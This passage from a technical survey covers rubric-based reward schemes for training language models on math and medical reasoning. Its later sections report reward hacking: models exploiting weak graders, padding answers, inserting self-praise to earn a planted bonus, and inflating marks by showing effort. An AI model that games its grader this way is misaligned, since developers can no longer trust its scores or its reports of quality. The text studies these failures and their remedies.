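Mang and colleagues replace the answer-only reward completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) writes a marking scheme for each problem, with points aimed at the six kinds of flaw and open to any valid method. The team discards problems on which Gemini's own answer is wrong. Gemini then marks sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a small grader, built on Qwen3-4B, learns to predict those marks. During training, a solution with mark m receives the reward

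$$r=\frac{m}{10}.$$

A correct answer with a worthless argument can therefore earn nothing.

The small grader misses some flawed reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, 17.6% of those it marked 10 had flawed reasoning, compared with 98.2% of those it marked 0.

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the answer reward and adds a second part. It trains a model on problems that combine text and images, such as geometry questions with diagrams. A lightly trained version of the model attempts each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reach the correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B (2025) compares them and turns the steps they share into scoring points, 3.5 per problem on average. GPT-OSS-20B (2025) then checks which points a new solution satisfies:

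$$r=\lambda\,r_{\text{answer}}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{points satisfied}}{\text{points in the scheme}}.$$

Here, $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 or 0, and λ sets how much the answer counts. The method needs neither a reference solution nor a stronger solver. But it produced schemes for only 67% of the problems, and the model rarely solves the rest, where partial credit would be most useful. A shortcut that appears in most successful attempts could also become a scoring point. The grader isn't given the image, so it can fail to notice when a solution misreads a diagram.

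In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attach marks to particular steps. GPT-5 (2025) attempts each problem several times, and the attempts are sorted into good and bad by their final answers. GPT-5 then compares the two groups and writes three kinds of item: expected steps, known mistakes and optional extras such as a cross-check. Each kind has a fixed total, divided equally among its items: 0.8 for expected steps, −1.0 for known mistakes and 1.0 for optional extras. With four expected steps and two known mistakes, a step that meets one expectation and makes one mistake scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

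GPT-OSS-20B (2025) decides which items apply and to which step of the solution. If step k of solution i scores $d_{k,i}$, the advantage for the text in that step is

$$A_{k,i}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}+\frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{s_k},$$

where $r_i$ is 90% for the correct answer and 10% for the required format, and $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ describe the scores for step k across the group. The algorithm can thus reward a good step in a failed solution and penalise a bad one in a successful solution. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, 18% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and 50% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. One weakness is that the formula compares steps by number, and the third steps of two solutions may have nothing to do with each other.

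### Gains and who measured them

The table compares each method with training on answers. Where a language model did the checking, it is named:

| Study and trained model | Measure | Checked by | Answer-only | Scoring points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, AIME 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | Final answers | 67.3% | 72.5% |
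| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | Final answers | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Final answers | 53.8% | 55.3% |
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correct answers that match the reasoning | A language model | 47.1% | 53.2% |

The answer-only column for Xie and colleagues shows DAPO, a refined version of GRPO whose training settings they reuse. Plain GRPO reached 58.5% and 61.7%, so comparing with it would exaggerate the effect of the scoring points. An earlier method that sums the points into one reward for the whole solution reached 69.0% and 73.1%. Most of the gain over DAPO therefore came from changes such as tying points to steps, rather than from adding a scheme.

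The largest gain in the table is the least certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, supplied the marks that the small grader learned from and judged the results. In human checks of a sample, Gemini detected flawed solutions well, with an F1 score of 0.90, and didn't favour the model trained on its schemes. But good accuracy on single solutions doesn't guarantee an accurate score, because one mistaken acceptance among 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved. If the model writes 70 flawed solutions with the correct answer and Gemini wrongly accepts 1% of such solutions, the chance of at least one mistake is about 50%.

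Mang and colleagues also report the gap between this measure and the usual count of correct final answers. Adding that gap back implies that the share of problems with at least one correct final answer rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. That gain doesn't depend on Gemini's grading, so the training clearly improved the model, though we can't tell from final answers whether its reasoning is sound.

Gemini's breakdown of the flaws suggests that the reasoning did improve. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and unchecked conditions, such as a possible division by zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

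Jia and colleagues used a language model to check whether the stated answer is the one the reasoning leads to, so a consistent but invalid argument passes. Having the grader judge solutions without scoring points raised the result from 47.1% to 49.4%. Adding the points raised it to 53.2%, a larger gain than the grader produced alone. Checking the points lengthened each training step by about 40%.

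*QED-Nano* is closer to the olympiad marking in earlier sections, because its rewards come from seven-mark schemes for whole proofs. Gemini 3 Pro (2025) wrote the schemes and GPT-OSS-20B (2025) marked the attempts. Before this training, the model had learned to imitate proofs by a much larger model, so the stages need separate rows:

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
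| Original 4B model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After training on marks | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro marked the two proof benchmarks, while IMO-AnswerBench is scored on final answers. Training on marks added almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench but 11.6 points on ProofBench, whose schemes have the same format as the training schemes. The model may partly have learned how to earn marks under that format. But it also gained 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench without training on answer-only questions, so it must have got better at mathematics too.

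An experienced evaluator on the *QED-Nano* team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the grader, Gemini 3 Pro. The evaluator agreed with most of Gemini's marks and disagreed strongly on only one proof, a computation-heavy solution to Problem 2 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that had an algebraic error and too many gaps. This is reassuring about the reported scores, but the model had trained against GPT-OSS-20B, so any tricks it learned would be more likely to work on that grader than on Gemini.

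### When the model learns to satisfy the grader

A model can raise its reward without improving if it learns to write solutions that the grader wrongly accepts. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, although the model need not intend it. The clearest measurements come from outside mathematics.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B model to answer medical and science questions. They used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini (2024), or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B (2025). Every 25 training steps, they looked at the scoring points that the model had newly earned and asked how many of them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected, weighting each point by its marks:

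| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the majority of these three judges on 83% of medical points and 76% of science points. The effects of training would have been hard to predict from these figures. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also peaked at step 200 under the weak grader and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas under the stronger grader it was still rising at the end of training.

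About a third of the wrongly credited points had two requirements, and the response met only one of them. In other cases the grader filled in a claim that the response never made, or accepted a passage that was only roughly on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Graders can wrongly credit a point such as "state and prove the lemma" when the response only states the lemma, so a scheme used for training should give separate marks for the proof.

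Even with the stronger grader, medical training had mixed results. Judges who had the scheme preferred the trained model's response to the original model's on 86% of questions, but without the scheme, the same judges preferred the original model's response on 78%. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the marks in the schemes rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of faults.

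Mathematical schemes can guard against this with deductions. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that deductions also help in training, though the differences are small. Their 8B model reached 72.0% with only the items for known mistakes, 71.4% with only the expected steps, and 72.5% with all three kinds of item.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known fault in the reward so that they could observe exploitation directly. Qwen3.5-27B (2026) gave each response an ordinary mark, and the program added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had an irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. A 4B model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, while its ordinary mark levelled off or fell. In the medical experiment with self-praise, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas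 training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

Exploitation began early in the two experiments where the feature was slightly more common in good responses (steps 68 and 116) and in one where it was slightly less common (step 91). It began latest, at steps 460 and 478, where the feature was most strongly associated with poor responses. If the same holds for proofs, models could exploit a grader's bias toward tidy lemmas and headings early in training, because good proofs often have them.

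*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with language models as judges. The judges were easy to exploit. Ordinary wrong solutions fooled them, and a filter for flattery or strange text would not have caught these.

Xie and colleagues found a different symptom in their 8B model, which repeatedly rechecked and rewrote its steps after training with one reward for the whole solution. On AIME 2025, 48.1% of its solutions got stuck in some form of loop, compared with 26.5% when rewards were tied to steps. They conclude that the model was inflating its marks by showing effort. Its solutions did contain 25.4 self-correction phrases on average, up from 0.9 before training. But the original model already looped in 56.8% of its solutions, mostly in other ways, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained only on answers. Some of the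 extra rechecking may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a stronger grader, but the grader marks every attempt during training, so cost and speed limit which model can be used. A cheaper precaution is to have a stronger model mark a sample of attempts at intervals. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps with a judge from a different model family. If the training grader's marks keep rising while the other judge's marks stall, training should stop.

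Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second grader. They show the trained model the marking scheme, have it write responses, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same text without the scheme. This difference shrinks as the model learns the scheme's criteria. Its best value came within 100 steps of the peak in the three judges' marks in all four main experiments, whereas the training grader's marks kept rising until the end of training or close to it. The signal can show when learning has stopped, but not whether the scheme rewards the right things.

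Other methods change the scheme. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of scoring points at each training step, so the model can't tune its responses to a fixed list. This would help less if the grader accepts a false lemma, because the grader will still accept it whenever the scoring point for that lemma is included. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the schemes before training begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) instead screens the graders, by predicting which known weaknesses a model would learn to exploit.

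When a proof problem has a final answer, developers can also combine the marks with a check of that answer, as Jia and colleagues and Xie and colleagues do. This limits the credit a persuasive wrong solution can get. When there is no final answer, experts need to read some of the proofs during training. Sampling the proofs with the highest marks is most useful, because those that the grader marks too generously tend to be among them.
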